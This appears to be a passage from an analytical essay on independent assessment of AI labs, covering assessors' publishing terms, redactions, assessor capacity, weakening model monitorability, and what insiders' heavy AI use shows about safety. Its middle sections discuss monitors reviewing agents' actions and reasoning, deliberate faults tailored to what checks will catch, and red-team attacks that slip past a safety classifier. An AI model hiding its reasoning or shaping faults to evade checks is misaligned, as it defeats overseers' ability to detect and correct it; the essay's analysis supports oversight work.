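Anthropic's publishing terms for outside assessors have improved. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, authors who know that a company can block publication may write more gently from the start. Under the newer terms, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, which is good evidence that an assessor can contradict the company it assesses.

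Parts of METR's November assessment are redacted, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR deserves more trust because it has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but the difference is one of degree.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this arrangement comes too early. A financial auditor applies published accounting rules, so an investor knows roughly what a clean audit means. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An assessor's verdict is therefore an expert opinion, and other researchers can't improve the methods behind it unless they can see the evidence. Anthropic would presumably reply that some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Both can be right about different parts of the evidence, but at least at first, the company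 decides which parts are too dangerous to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes a partial remedy. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the company's management, will receive the complete report, including the parts withheld from the public. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions. But it is still part of OpenAI's own governance, so a regulator or an independent court of appeal would be a stronger check.

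Outside testers also have too little capacity. Axios reports that the speed of AI development and the rising cost of computing power are straining them. Even a thorough six-week assessment may describe models that the company has replaced by the time the report appears. Findings about whether the company's own checks work go out of date more slowly, so assessors are better placed to examine those checks than to replace them.

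### Models are becoming harder to monitor

All of these approaches require some visible sign when an AI system does something wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested advanced models for UK AISI before release. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make the models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor can review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. If these reveal less, a classifier, a responsible employee and an outside assessor all have less to work with. The finding concerns how easily people could detect misbehaviour and doesn't show that models misbehave more often.

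UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Nearly all the evidence about practitioners' checks concerns mistakes. The faults in Bun, the wrong physics formulas and the free-delivery error all came from systems that, as far as anyone can tell, were working on their assigned tasks.

A fault is deliberate if it follows from a goal that conflicts with the user's, whether or not the system is conscious. Unlike an honest mistake, a deliberate fault may depend on what the checks are likely to find, so a catch rate measured on honest mistakes could greatly overstate how often checks catch deliberate faults. Apollo's attacks on Anthropic's classifier are more relevant to this danger than the planted commands, because people designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Even so, the 7% miss rate applies only to attacks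 that Apollo thought of, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### What the public can infer from insiders' heavy use

AI practitioners know the tools well and suffer if bad code breaks their own systems, so their heavy use is good evidence that AI is useful to them, but much weaker evidence that it is safe for other purposes. Anthropic's staff said they tended to delegate work that was easy to check, and their good experience comes mainly from that work. A model that writes excellent code when tests can check it may still give poor advice on whether a safety argument is sound, where no test is available and a persuasive mistake looks much like a good answer.

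A long record without a serious incident supports only a limited conclusion. If 1,000 similar tasks produce no incident, and people would have noticed any that occurred, we can be 95% confident the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If people would notice only one incident in ten, this upper limit rises to about 3 in 100. If they wouldn't notice any, the record sets no limit. These limits don't apply to tasks unlike the ones in the record, such as running a power grid.

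Insiders also work under different conditions, with colleagues who built the model, internal monitoring and, often, newer models than the public can use. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so the public could know least about the models that OpenAI's staff are using to build the next ones. An engineer who lets an agent run overnight is accepting a risk to her employer's servers, but an incident like the one at Hugging Face would also harm people who never chose to use the agent.

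Careful engineers check each other's code too, so insiders' checking of AI tools doesn't show that the tools are bad. Experts in Pew's survey were far more hopeful about AI than the public and about as worried about inaccurate answers, and those views are compatible. The public would learn more from knowing which tasks insiders won't give to AI, and how often their checks catch errors planted in the work they do give it. Anthropic has published a little of the first kind of evidence by continuing to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
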